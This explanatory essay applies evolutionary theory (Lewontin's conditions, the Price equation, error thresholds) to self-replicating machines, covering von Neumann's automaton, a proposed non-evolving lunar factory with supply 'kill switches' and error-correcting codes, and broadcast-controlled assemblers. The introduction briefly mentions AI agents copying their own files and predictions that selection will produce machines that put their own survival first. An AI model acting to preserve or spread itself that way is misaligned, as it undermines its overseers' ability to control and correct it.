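# Natural Selection and Fitness in Self-Replicating Machines and Software

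## What selection needs, and what fitness means

Natural selection is the process by which some variants in a population become more common than others because they leave more offspring and the offspring resemble their parents. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler applied the idea to machines. His article *Darwin Among the Machines* predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine*.

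Writers now see natural selection in many kinds of things that get copied. The mathematician John von Neumann designed, on paper, an automaton that builds a duplicate of itself, and engineers have sketched a lunar factory that would do the same. Programmers have written programs that copy themselves inside a computer's memory. People pass chatbot prompts to one another, AI agents (programs in which a language model acts through software tools) can copy their own files, and companies run many copies of the AI models that sell. Writers who see selection in these cases often predict what it will produce, such as machines that put their own survival first. Judging those predictions requires some biological theory about what selection needs, what "fitness" measures, and how far a case can fall short of the requirements before the comparison with living things stops being useful.

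A replicator is anything that has copies and causes them to resemble it. Bacteria, genes and computer files are replicators. A car on an assembly line is not, because its likeness to the car ahead of it comes from the plans and the tooling. A dent in one car does not reappear in the next. A lineage is a replicator together with all its descendants.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the summary of Darwin's argument that most later writers start from. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced it to three principles:

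1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heritable fitness).

The list does not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance could be genetic or cultural. It does not require scarcity either. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population rises, although neither strain takes anything from the other. The list is also not limited to organisms. Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and he discussed molecules, cell parts, cells, individuals and whole populations in turn. He also complained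 that theory about selection above and below the level of the individual went far beyond the evidence.

Experiments with RNA gave evidence of selection among molecules. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made some copies with mistakes, and some of these mutants multiplied faster than the original. One mutant resisted a substance that slows RNA synthesis. With that substance present, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by roughly 1,450 to one after 41 minutes. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Fitness is therefore a property of a type in a particular environment.

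Lewontin's account of the earliest organic molecules follows the view current in 1970, that they formed by ordinary chemical reactions and that none served as a template for another. The molecules could be numerous and varied, and some could last longer than others, but natural selection could not act on them because they had neither reproduction nor heredity.

### Units of selection and units of evolution

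Selection can occur without changes accumulating over generations. The British evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith therefore distinguished between a unit of selection and a unit of evolution. A unit of selection is an entity whose variants differ in how many offspring they produce. A unit of evolution must also have heredity, so that its offspring inherit the variations and selection can build on earlier changes.

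Spiegelman's RNA molecules are both. A hypothetical example of something that is only a unit of selection is a group of insect larvae that feed together on one leaf. Groups with many cooperative larvae produce more surviving adults than groups with few. The adults then leave, mate in a single swarm and scatter their eggs over fresh leaves. Some groups do better than others because of their make-up, but no group is the parent of any later group, so the groups do not evolve, although the larvae may.

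Heredity can also fail for one trait in a creature that inherits everything else. Lewontin pointed to populations in which individuals carrying two different versions of a gene do best. If both versions are equally common, half of every parent's offspring will on average be of this mixed type, whichever versions the parent carries. The mixed type does best in each generation, but its offspring are on average no fitter than anyone else's, so the makeup of the population doesn't change.

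The philosopher David Hull made a related distinction between what selection acts on and what changes as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* reports that he called the things that change "evolvers", and that these are usually lineages (lines of descent). An individual may or may not reproduce before it dies, but it does not itself evolve.

Multiplication matters as well as heredity. One could loosely call a butterfly the offspring of a caterpillar, but each caterpillar can have only one. The philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2018) notes in *Individuals* that where individuals can only be replaced and never multiply, they can differ in fitness only if the population keeps shrinking. The same limit applies whenever one machine or program simply replaces its predecessor.

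Selection may also favor a trait at one level and oppose it at another. Lewontin described a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles inside the cell spread at the expense of normal ones, but a fungus with only abnormal particles dies. The trait helps the particle and harms the organism, so whether it is "fit" depends on which of the two is counted.

### Realised and expected fitness

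"Fitness" refers to two quantities. Realised fitness is the number of copies a replicator or a type actually leaves. Expected fitness is the number a type tends to leave in a given environment, setting aside the effects of chance.

Two types with the same expected fitness can easily leave different numbers of copies. Suppose each type has ten members, and every member has an even chance of leaving two copies or none. Each member's expected fitness is one copy, yet one type will leave more copies than the other in about 82 of every 100 trials. Biologists call such change drift. It is largest in small populations, and an observer who has only the counts from a single run can hardly distinguish it from a real advantage.

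If fitness meant only the number of copies left, "the fittest leave the most copies" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. Expected fitness can explain the number of copies because it ties that number to a tendency of the type, one that would appear again if the same situation recurred. Expected fitness is also needed for forecasts. Philosophers dispute how to define this tendency precisely, even for organisms.

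Engineers who breed designs by computer use "fitness" for a third number, the score they give each candidate. They copy the candidates with the highest scores. The designer chooses what the score rewards. The score equals realised fitness only if the copying follows it exactly, and a program that gets copied some other way can have a low score and a high realised fitness.

### The Price equation

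In 1970 George Price, working at University College London, published a short formula that splits any change in a population into a part due to differences in reproduction and a part due to what happens in the copying. Price (1970) wrote it for the frequency of a gene, but it holds for any trait one can put a number on. With slightly tidied notation:

ΔQ = Cov(z, q) / z̄ + E(z × Δq) / z̄

Here q is an individual's value for the trait, for example 1 if it has the trait and 0 if not. Q is the average of q over the population, so ΔQ is the change in the trait's share from one generation to the next. An individual leaves z copies, and z̄ is the average of z. Δq is the difference in q between an individual and the average of its copies. E means the average over the parents.

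The selection term is Cov(z, q) / z̄. The covariance, Cov, is the average of the product z × q minus the product of the averages of z and q. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The transmission term, E(z × Δq) / z̄, measures how far copies differ from their originals, giving more weight to originals with many copies.

In a population of 100 replicators, 50 have a trait and leave three copies each, while the other 50 lack it and leave one copy each. The next generation has 150 with the trait and 50 without, so the trait's share has risen from 50% to 75%. In the equation, the average number of copies, z, is 2 and the average of q is 0.5. The average of z times q is 1.5, because half the population contributes 3 and the other half contributes 0. The covariance is therefore 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and dividing by 2 gives 0.25, the rise of 25 percentage points.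 The transmission term is zero because copying was exact. If these conditions hold, the share rises to 90% in the following generation and to about 96% in the one after. The gains shrink because the population varies less in the trait each generation, and once every member has it, the covariance is zero.

Now leave reproduction as it was and make the copying worse.

| How copies get the trait | Selection term | Transmission term | New share |
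|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | +25 points | 0 | 75% |
| One in five copies of a trait-bearer loses it | +25 points | −15 points | 60% |
| One in three copies of a trait-bearer loses it | +25 points | −25 points | 50% |
| Every copy gets it or not by the toss of a coin | +25 points | −25 points | 50% |

The coin toss illustrates Maynard Smith's distinction numerically. The trait triples its bearers' output, so they are units of selection, but without heredity the whole gain is lost in transmission. The case where one copy in three loses the trait is a greater problem for Lewontin's claim. All three of his principles hold, since the replicators vary, they differ in reproduction, and trait-bearers have fitter offspring than the others do. Lewontin wrote that while the principles hold, a population "will undergo evolutionary change", but this population does not change, because copying errors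 remove exactly what selection adds.

Price thought his equation of no advantage for numerical calculation but of great use for reasoning. He suggested drawing a scatter diagram with the trait along one axis and the number of offspring along the other, and fitting a straight line. Change by selection is proportional to the slope of that line. Anyone with a story about why deer shed their antlers or why dolphins play should first ask whether, on the story's own assumptions, the line would have an appreciable slope. The same test suits a story about why AI systems will become selfish. (Price extended the mathematics in 1972 to groups nested within groups.)

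The equation holds for any set of figures, and z is the number of copies individuals actually left, so the selection term reflects luck as well as merit. In the coin-tossing example of two equally good types, it would differ from zero in those same 82 trials out of 100. The equation also applies where nothing reproduces. One of Price's examples was a college course that students with a high IQ are more likely to pass. The covariance gives the difference in average IQ between those who start and those who finish, though no student has been copied. A positive selection term is therefore poor evidence of the kind of evolution that builds up new abilities.

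### From paradigm to marginal cases

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, argued that short recipes like Lewontin's can serve either to cover every genuine case of evolution by natural selection or to describe a mechanism whose workings are plain. A recipe broad enough to cover every case tends to describe the mechanism badly. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a space in which populations vary by degree along several dimensions. O'Connor (2012) explains this approach in a review of the book, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures, occupy one region of the space. Marginal cases lie elsewhere and show something like selection, but have little capacity to evolve such structures.

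Godfrey-Smith gave three dimensions most of the attention:

- Fidelity of heredity (H) is how closely offspring match their parents. In a symposium on the book, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett spelled out what happens when it is very low: faulty copying destroys improvements faster than they can accumulate, an outcome biologists call error catastrophe.
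- Continuity of the fitness landscape (C) is high when small changes in a replicator make small changes in its fitness. When it is low, no path of gradual improvement leads to the better designs, and the population gets stuck on poor ones.
- Dependence on intrinsic character (S) is the degree to which success comes from a replicator's own features, such as the length of a limb, and not from outside events such as a lightning strike. When it is low, the result is drift.

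The cells of an animal's body are a marginal case of a Darwinian population, even though they reproduce a great deal. They divide, vary a little and pass on their variations. But only cells in the line that leads to eggs and sperm have any long-term descendants, and whether a cell is in that line depends on where it is in the body and hardly at all on its own merits, so S is low. Godfrey-Smith calls the process that brought this about "de-Darwinizing". As cells came together into organisms that reproduce as wholes, they lost much of their independent evolution, a change that cancer partly reverses.

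Other dimensions on the list are the amount of variation and the strength of reproductive competition. Stencel (2016), in *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*, explains competition as a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much one individual's gain in fitness reduces another's. Lewontin's bacteria in unlimited broth would score near 0. Godfrey-Smith called the list "obviously incomplete", and Boudry and Friederich add dimensions that matter for technology. Engineers borrow from any design they can see, while an individual in paradigm cases inherits only from a few parents. Designers can also foresee the effects of a change and make large leaps, unlike the mostly small and undirected variation in living things.

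O'Connor questions whether any of this can be measured. An organism passes on some traits faithfully and others hardly at all, so it is unclear what single number H should have. Two populations could also share the same average C but evolve quite differently, if one had a moderately smooth landscape throughout and the other had a landscape half flat and half jagged. Godfrey-Smith replied that the values could be as coarse as high, medium and low if need be, and called the space a heuristic device. O'Connor answers that coarse labels do not help either, since neither of her two landscapes is obviously the "high" one. Her objection seems right about numbers, but the scale is still useful as a checklist for identifying where a supposed case of selection departs from the paradigm, and which of selection's usual effects one should therefore stop expecting.

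### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

Reproducing things also differ in where their copying machinery sits. Godfrey-Smith divides them into three broad classes, with no sharp borders between them. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterial cell, needs food and suitable conditions, but the machinery that makes the new cell is inside the old one. A collective reproducer has parts that can themselves reproduce. An animal made of cells is the standard example, and a honey-bee colony comes close. A scaffolded reproducer depends entirely on machinery outside itself. A virus has to enter a cell and induce it to make more viruses, and a gene relies on a cell to copy it.

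Godfrey-Smith uses three features to judge how clearly a collective reproduces. The first is a bottleneck, a stage at which life starts again from a single cell or something similarly small, so that one mutation there can affect everything that grows afterwards. The second is a division between parts that reproduce and parts that do not, and the third is overall integration. Humans score high on all three, while a buffalo herd that grows and splits in two scores low.

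A replicator can depend on scaffolding and still be a paradigm case of evolution. Retroviruses, the group that includes HIV, cannot reproduce without a host cell, but Godfrey-Smith counts them among the paradigm cases because they vary, pass on small variations reliably and evolve fast. Computer viruses also depend on a host, but Boudry and Friederich put most of them near the margin for a different reason, which is that most have no source of mutation.

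The philosopher James Griesemer proposed that true reproduction requires material overlap, with offspring made partly out of the parent. Godfrey-Smith objected that a new retrovirus particle contains no piece of the old one, except when material happens to be recycled. The parent determines the particle's form, but the infected cell builds it from the cell's own materials. Retroviruses plainly evolve, so selection cannot require material overlap. The lack of shared atoms between a file and its copy therefore does not prevent selection in software.

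Dennett put an extreme case of indirect reproduction to Godfrey-Smith. A couple, Herb and Alice, have their genomes read into a computer. A program shuffles the two sequences as sexual reproduction would, a laboratory builds the resulting DNA from scratch, and a child, Hal, grows from it. Both philosophers agreed that Hal is the offspring of Herb and Alice, but they disagreed about why. Dennett thought the case all but proved that inheritance is at bottom the transmission of information. Godfrey-Smith held that the re-creation of structure in a new generation is what counts, and that a computer is merely one means of achieving it. The machine cases don't depend on who is right, because both accept a line of descent that passes partly through a description stored in a machine that belongs to neither parent.

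### Four questions for each case

Godfrey-Smith would apply the same test to genes, organisms, groups, artifacts and ideas, asking whether they vary, pass on traits when they reproduce, and differ in reproductive success. Splitting this test into four questions helps when applying it to machines and software.

Counting offspring requires deciding what is being copied, which can be hard even in botany. Hundreds of quaking aspens that look like separate trees may be stems from a single root system. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions produced asexually from one seed are a single scattered individual, "a very large tree with no investment in trunk". Godfrey-Smith rejects the general principle behind this view because it would mean that a bacterium dividing without mutation does not reproduce, and bacteria clearly evolve. With software, one may count stored files, running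 programs or the products built around them, and a type may be spreading by one count while declining by another.

Selection needs variation that is inherited. DNA copying is very accurate but not perfect. Godfrey-Smith estimates about 1.8 single-letter changes each time a human cell divides, in a genome of some six billion letters. Digital copying can be more exact, which preserves the results of past selection but may leave no new variation for selection to act on. The variation then has to come from another source, often people, whose changes are not random.

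In an ecosystem setting, the number of copies a variant gets depends on its own success at persisting and spreading, as it does for wild animals. In a breeder setting, people decide which variants to copy, as they do with dogs and wheat, and they favour the traits they want. Lewontin's principles cover selection in both settings without distinguishing them, but the two settings favour very different traits.

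Inherited information can be kept inside the replicator or outside it. A bacterium has a carried description, meaning that it contains the instructions for building it and copies them when it reproduces. A machine may instead rely on an external description, which is stored elsewhere and not copied by the machine. For example, a factory might build from plans sent by a transmitter. Damage to such a factory is not passed on unless it alters the plans, and whoever keeps the plans can change every later machine with a single edit.

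## Machines that carry their own description: von Neumann's automaton and a lunar factory

In September 1948 John von Neumann gave a lecture on how a machine could build a copy of itself. Living things reproduce, and some of their lineages have become far more complex over time. Everyday machines, however, suggest that a machine could not copy itself, or at least not for long. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of its product as well as the equipment to follow it. If that always held, each generation of machines would be simpler than the one before.

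Von Neumann had a practical reason for wanting to know how machines could reproduce and evolve. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, he saw self-reproduction and evolution as ways to produce automata complex enough to solve difficult problems in science and engineering.

### Constructor, copier, controller and tape

The machine that von Neumann (1951) described in *The general and logical theory of automata*, the published lecture, floats in a reservoir stocked with about a dozen kinds of simple part. In talks from the same period the parts included rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld or cut a joint, and switches that process signals. The machine has three units and a tape:

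- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts around it.
- The copier, B, duplicates any tape, mark by mark, without acting on the marks.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on and off in the right order.
- The tape, φ(A + B + C), holds a description of the three units.

Reproduction takes three steps:

1. C feeds the tape to A, which follows it as a set of instructions and builds a new A, B and C.
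2. C feeds the same tape to B, which makes a second tape.
3. C inserts the second tape into the new machine and sets the machine loose.

Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, puts the whole process in one line, with an arrow for construction:

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

Using the tape in two ways avoids an infinite regress. A tape that described the entire machine would have to describe itself, including its description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann's tape describes only the three units. The offspring gets its tape from the copier, which can duplicate a tape without any description of it.

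A machine might also copy itself without a tape, by examining its own parts. Von Neumann considered this and saw several difficulties, which Taylor collects. A working machine moves and reacts, so examining it would disturb it, while a tape stays still. The machine's parts also join in every direction, so their exact positions are harder to record than the single line of marks on a tape. These difficulties do not prove that machines without tapes could never evolve, and other researchers have since designed systems that reproduce by self-inspection.

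The copier also lets a machine produce something more complicated than itself. The copier has a fixed size but can duplicate a tape of any length, and the constructor can build whatever the tape describes. If a change to the tape adds to the description, the offspring can be more complicated than the parent. Von Neumann concluded that only machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts are bound to make simpler machines. He had no good estimate of that number, but thought it was in the millions.

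### Which changes the offspring inherit

The tape can also describe a fourth machine, D, which does a job unrelated to reproduction. The parent then builds A, B, C and D and copies the longer tape. Von Neumann asked what happens if one element of this system changes at random.

| Place of the change | Effect on the machine itself | Effect on its descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Tape, in the description of D | None | They have a different D and still reproduce |
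| Tape, in the description of A, B or C | None | The next generation is usually sterile |
| The actual unit A, B or C | It usually fails to reproduce properly | Usually none, because there are no descendants or they follow the unchanged tape |
| The actual machine D | D works differently | None |

If a girder in D is bent, the next machine will have a straight one, because the tape still describes a straight girder. But if the tape mistakenly describes a bent girder, all later machines in that lineage will have one.

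Some damage to the machinery can still reach later generations. A faulty copier may put errors on the tapes it makes, and the offspring inherit them. A worn constructor may build a slightly inaccurate constructor, which builds a worse one, even though every tape is perfect. Von Neumann set this problem aside by assuming idealised parts, but builders of real machines would have to deal with it.

Von Neumann wanted a definition of self-reproduction that excluded growing crystals, which also make more of themselves. He therefore required that a self-reproducing thing be able to undergo mutations that its offspring inherit. In Maynard Smith's terms, he was looking for a unit of evolution. He compared the tape to a gene and the copier to the duplication of genetic material in a dividing cell, although he thought a natural gene probably holds only general cues, not a complete description.

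He also thought that the tape should list the steps of construction in order, like a recipe, instead of showing how the finished pieces fit together. Taylor points out that this helps evolution, because a change to an early step can alter the whole form of the offspring, while a change to a late step adjusts a detail. Mutations then have effects of many sizes, and selection can use the small ones to improve a design gradually.

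The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, saw the same arrangement in biology. Organisms can evolve greater complexity through changes to their genetic instructions, without a redesign of their basic biochemical machinery.

The design allows complexity to grow but does not make growth likely. Von Neumann wanted D to become more capable, yet D helps a lineage to spread only if it helps the machines to reproduce. If building D takes as long as building A, B and C together, a mutant that has lost the description of D would reproduce twice as fast. Starting from one machine of each type, the mutants would outnumber the originals by about 1,000 to one after ten of the originals' generations. Von Neumann listed evolution towards greater efficiency as an open question, since nobody had defined "efficiency" for such machines.

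Von Neumann worked out the details for only one environment, an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its neighbours. A machine and its tape fill about 200,000 cells. The first computer implementation, somewhat simplified, appeared in 1995, and others followed. Freitas and Merkle (2004) report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that its programmer, Umberto Pesavento, could show the constructor working but could not simulate a complete reproduction. When another programmer left the simulation running for a week, it got less than halfway down the tape. The machine also cannot repair itself, so almost any outside damage could stop it.

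### Langton's loop

In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton realised that a machine can build itself without being able to build everything else, just as living organisms do. Earlier designs on grids had used loops of cells to store information, and Langton made such a loop reproduce on its own. It takes up 86 cells in a grid where each cell has eight possible states. An arm grows out of one corner, bends round and closes to form a second loop. Like von Neumann's tape, the signals circulating in the loop serve both as instructions that direct the arm's growth and as data that pass into the new loop.

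The loop can be so small because the grid's rules determine how the arm forms its walls, how it closes and how the two loops separate. These rules are the same for every cell, and no loop carries them or can alter them. The loop's own signals are little more than commands to lengthen and turn the arm. In von Neumann's design, by contrast, the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller in full, and the grid supplies only very simple actions. Later researchers made even smaller loops. In 1993 James Reggia and colleagues described a five-cell loop that copies itself in 17 steps.

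Such small replicators have little room for useful variation. Nearly every signal in Langton's loop takes part in reproduction, so a random change is likely to stop the loop from reproducing. Taylor distinguishes replicators with limited heredity, which have only a few forms that can reproduce, from those with indefinite heredity, which have an unlimited number. He thinks this distinction matters more for evolution than how much of the work of reproduction is done by the surroundings. Later researchers have extended the loops so that they can evolve.

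Help from the surroundings can make evolution easier. If the environment does the copying, no mutation in the replicator can break the copier, and Taylor suggests that a good starting point for open-ended evolution would work this way. The variants must then differ in something else that affects their success. In a grid devised by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its neighbours are 1, and otherwise becomes 0. This rule repeatedly copies any starting pattern. Every pattern can reproduce, but selection cannot favour one over another of the same size, because a pattern's arrangement does not affect its success.

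### The error threshold

Von Neumann's machines need longer tapes to become more complex, and a longer tape has more places where a copying error can occur. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how copying errors limit the length of self-copying molecules. Freitas and Merkle quote the physicist Christoph Adami as saying that Eigen's theory also describes self-copying programs well.

Consider a large population in which some machines have the original tape and all the others have tapes with errors. Three quantities determine what happens:

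- s is the number of copies an original leaves for every copy a mutant leaves.
- F is the chance that a copy of an original is exact.
- x is the originals' share of the population.

Assume that further errors never turn a mutant back into an original. For every copy that a mutant leaves, an original leaves s copies, of which sF are exact. The originals' share in the next generation is therefore

x′ = sFx / (sx + 1 − x)

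When originals are rare, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, so x′ is close to sFx. Their share then rises if sF is greater than 1 and falls if it is less. The originals persist only if

sF > 1

and in that case their share settles at (sF − 1) / (s − 1). The same condition holds when parents go on working alongside their offspring, provided that s compares the numbers of new copies.

This explains why the population in the Price equation example did not change when one copy in three lost the trait. With s = 3 and F = 2/3, the formula gives a stable share of one half. If two copies in three lost the trait, sF would equal 1, and the trait would gradually disappear even though its bearers would still leave three times as many copies as the others.

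The chance of an exact copy falls as the tape gets longer. If each bit has a chance p of being wrong and the tape has L bits, then F = (1 − p)^L, which is very close to e^(−pL) when p is small. The condition becomes

L < ln(s) / p

where ln is the natural logarithm. With one error per million bits, a type that multiplies twice as fast as its mutants can keep a tape of about 690,000 bits. If it multiplies 1,000 times as fast, the limit is only about 6.9 million bits. More accurate copying makes a much larger difference, because halving the error rate doubles the permissible length.

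L counts only the bits in which a change matters, so a tape with unused stretches can be longer. Above the limit, mutants replace the original type and errors accumulate over the generations, which is the error catastrophe that Dennett described. The limit also poses a puzzle about early life, because accurate copying needs elaborate machinery, which needs a long description, which needs accurate copying. Engineers can avoid the puzzle by providing accurate machinery from the start.

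### A lunar factory designed not to evolve

The capacity to evolve is a hazard in a working factory. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), aerospace engineer Alex Ellery and computer scientist A. E. Eiben proposed machines for the Moon that would copy themselves from local materials without evolving. A 3D printer would read a program from magnetic core memory, which stores each bit in a small magnetised ring, and print the circuits the program specifies. When they wrote, work on 3D-printed electric motors was nearly complete, but nobody on the project had yet printed a vacuum tube, which the machine's electronics would depend on.

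Self-copying is attractive because the number of machines grows so quickly. If each machine makes two others per generation and keeps working, the population triples each time. After 13 generations one machine has become 3^13, or about 1.6 million. (Ellery and Eiben give roughly two million. The sum they print comes to 2.4 million, because it adds together the populations of all 13 generations and so counts surviving machines repeatedly.)

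This calculation assumes that machines do not wear out. Freitas and Merkle think a replicator would probably become worn or damaged after making a finite number of copies. If each machine stopped working after making two copies, the 13th generation would have only 8,192 machines.

Ellery and Eiben name two dangers: uncontrolled growth in numbers and unwanted changes in what the machines are and do. They sort the possible arrangements by where production happens and whether the copies vary.

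| | Central production | Distributed production |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Conventional factory | Self-replicators that do not evolve |
| Mutated copies | EvoSphere | Self-replicators that evolve |

EvoSphere is Eiben's plan for a population of robots that evolve under supervision. One facility builds all the robots, they train in a nursery, and only those that do their job well in a test arena may reproduce. Their designs can recombine freely, but the operators can stop further evolution by shutting the facility down. This is a breeder setting, since people decide what counts as doing the job well.

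Central production is the safest choice for the Moon too, but Ellery and Eiben consider it impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication. They prefer machines that build identical copies wherever they are, with several safeguards. The machines could receive messages but not send them to one another, which would keep them from pooling their computing power. The artificial neural networks that control them would have fixed settings so that the machines could not learn new behaviour.

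People could stop the machines from copying themselves by cutting off either of two scarce supplies, which would act as "kill switches". The first is salt, which people would send from Earth because sodium and chlorine are rare on the Moon. Without it, the machines could not make certain magnets, silicone plastics or clear glass. The second is a group of elements, tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which the machines need for motors, tool steel and light sensors. A central depot at the lunar south pole would supply these from asteroid material. Ellery and Eiben note that the depots would become bottlenecks as the number of machines grew, and that the salt restriction would not work on Mars.

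Supply controls limit the number of copies but do not prevent inheritance. If the machines could pass on changes, a shortage of salt would favour any variant that needed less of it, and in time the switch might stop working. Error correction addresses this problem by leaving few variants for selection to act on.

### Majority votes, parity bits and checksums

Ellery and Eiben give one error per million bits as a typical rate for spacecraft communications. If a lunar machine copied a billion-bit description at that rate, each copy would have about 1,000 errors. The chance of an exact copy would be e^(−1000), or about one in 10^434, so no realistic advantage over mutants could preserve the original description.

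If the machine stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote whenever it copies the tape, the result is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong. The probability of that is about 3 × (one in a million)², or three in a trillion. A billion bits then give about 0.003 errors per copy of the tape, so roughly 997 copies in 1,000 are exact, and the original type persists if it multiplies 0.3% faster than its mutants. The machine must take the vote at every copying and write three fresh copies of each bit from the result, because otherwise single errors would build up until two of the three copies of the same bit were wrong.

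Even so, a large population will include some faulty machines. Of the 1.6 million machines after 13 generations, nearly 5,000 received a tape with a new copying error. Many of these machines went on to build others. If the errors do not affect reproduction, about 41,000 machines, or 2.6% of the population, carry a new or inherited error.

More redundancy would reduce these numbers sharply. Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies of each instruction, modeled on the Space Shuttle's five redundant computers. A majority vote among the five copies fails only if at least three are wrong, which gives about one error in every 100 million tape copies. The chance of even one miscopied machine among the 1.6 million would then be less than 2%.

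Voting is an inefficient method, however. Engineers usually add parity bits, which are extra bits calculated from the data that make it possible to locate an error:

- A Hamming (7,4) code adds three parity bits to every four data bits and can correct one wrong bit in each group of seven. In the example it would leave about 0.005 faulty groups per copy, nearly as good as voting among three, with a tape 1.75 times the original length instead of three times.
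- A Reed-Solomon (255,223) code, part of a recommended standard for spacecraft, adds 32 check symbols to every 223 data symbols and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols in each group. It makes the tape only 14% longer.

Reed-Solomon codes also handle bursts of errors well, because several wrong bits within one symbol count as a single wrong symbol. The calculations for the votes and the Hamming code assume that errors occur independently, so a scratch across neighbouring bits could do more damage than calculated. Ellery and Eiben expect errors in bursts and propose several layers of coding.

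A checksum, a short number calculated from the whole tape, could stop most of the remaining errors. Before building, the machine would recalculate the number from the new tape and stop if it did not match the original. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one random corruption in four billion, so almost none of the nearly 5,000 miscopied machines or their descendants would be built. The machine would have to abandon about 0.3% of copying attempts.

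A checksum makes almost every mutation lethal, but it cannot replace error correction, because without correction practically every tape would fail the check and the machines would never reproduce. Ellery and Eiben discuss a similar possibility, in which machines are so brittle that any mutation disables them. They cite research with Avida, a computer world of self-copying programs, as evidence that self-replication does not guarantee an ability to evolve.

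The parent must also pass on the original checksum. If it calculated a new one from the miscopied tape, the error would pass every later check. Hardware can fail too. In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, von Neumann noted that a second machine can check the first for errors, but then nothing checks the second, and adding a third to do so leaves the third unchecked.

For the lunar factory, the remaining risk is small. If the checker failed once in a million times, independently of the copier, the expected number of miscopied machines would fall from nearly 5,000 to about 0.005. A miscopied machine would usually be sterile, since its own checker would reject its tape. The error could start an evolving lineage only if it also disabled that checker. A design flaw is more worrying, because it could make the copier and checker fail together in every machine.

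Ellery and Eiben also propose a limit on the number of generations, like the shortening of chromosome ends that limits how often many animal cells can divide. Ellery (2022) returned to this idea in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*. The limit needs strong protection, because a mutant with a broken counter could go on multiplying after the others had stopped. Suppose the counter takes up 1,000 of the billion bits and any error there disables it. With voting among three and no checksum, the chance that a counter fails somewhere in the population within 13 generations is about one in 200.

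Ellery and Eiben conceded that coding might only slow evolution, since errors would eventually appear if the population kept growing. They also considered letting the machines evolve towards goals that people choose, but they doubted that anyone could fully control the process and wrote that partial control "offers an illusion of control where there is none".

### Copying errors in interstellar probes

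Self-copying machines also appear in debates about extraterrestrial life. A civilisation could send out a probe that builds copies of itself at the next star, which could then travel on and do the same. If such probes could fill the galaxy, we need to explain why nobody has found one in the solar system. Kowald (2015), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposed that error catastrophe can explain this.

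Errors on the tape alone seem unlikely to be enough. Suppose a lineage crosses 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy, in hops of ten light-years and makes one copy at each stop, for 10,000 copies in a row. With a billion-bit tape and voting among three, the lineage would collect about 30 errors, some of which could be fatal. With voting among five, it would have about one chance in 10,000 of collecting even one error. The tape would also have to survive long flights through radiation, but a probe could vote and rewrite it on the way.

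Errors in construction are a better candidate. Codes protect the description, but a worn constructor can still build a less accurate one, so the probes would have to measure and correct their own tools at every stop. Selection might also remove faults less effectively than the error threshold suggests, because a faulty probe that arrives alone at a star has no accurate competitors there. Any such explanation must still apply to every civilisation that builds probes, since a single one with sufficiently accurate machines could fill the galaxy.

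Ellery instead concludes from the absence of probes that there are no other technological civilisations. As Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022) summarises his argument, humans are already developing self-replication, so probes should be common if other such civilisations exist. That inference depends on copying being reliable enough over thousands of generations. The coding calculations support that assumption for the tape, but no one has yet built a machine that could test it for the constructor.

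## Machines that receive their instructions from outside: the broadcast design

Error-correcting codes and checksums protect a description that a machine carries and copies. In 1992 Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer and nanotechnology researcher, proposed removing the description from the machine. He was designing a molecular assembler, a hypothetical microscopic machine that would build objects, including more assemblers, by putting molecules in place. In his proposal, known as the broadcast architecture, one large computer would hold the plans and transmit instructions to a great many assemblers. Its advocates expect such machines to multiply quickly without evolving, because they would store no description to miscopy.

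### Building from a broadcast

Merkle's first design of 1992 still had a computer inside each assembler. Broadcasting saved memory, since an assembler needed to store only enough instructions to last until the next transmission. By the end of the year, according to Freitas and Merkle, he had moved all the computing into a single machine of ordinary size. The assemblers were now "gutless wonders" that could interpret little more than an instruction to move an arm one nanometre to the left.

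Such machines reproduce in four steps:

1. The central computer works out the sequence of movements that assembles one machine.
2. It transmits the sequence one instruction at a time, and every machine in range carries out each instruction as it arrives.
3. At the end of the sequence, each machine has built another with the same arm and the same receiver.
4. The computer sends the sequence again, and the number of machines doubles again.

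When there are enough machines, the computer transmits a different sequence and all of them build a product instead.

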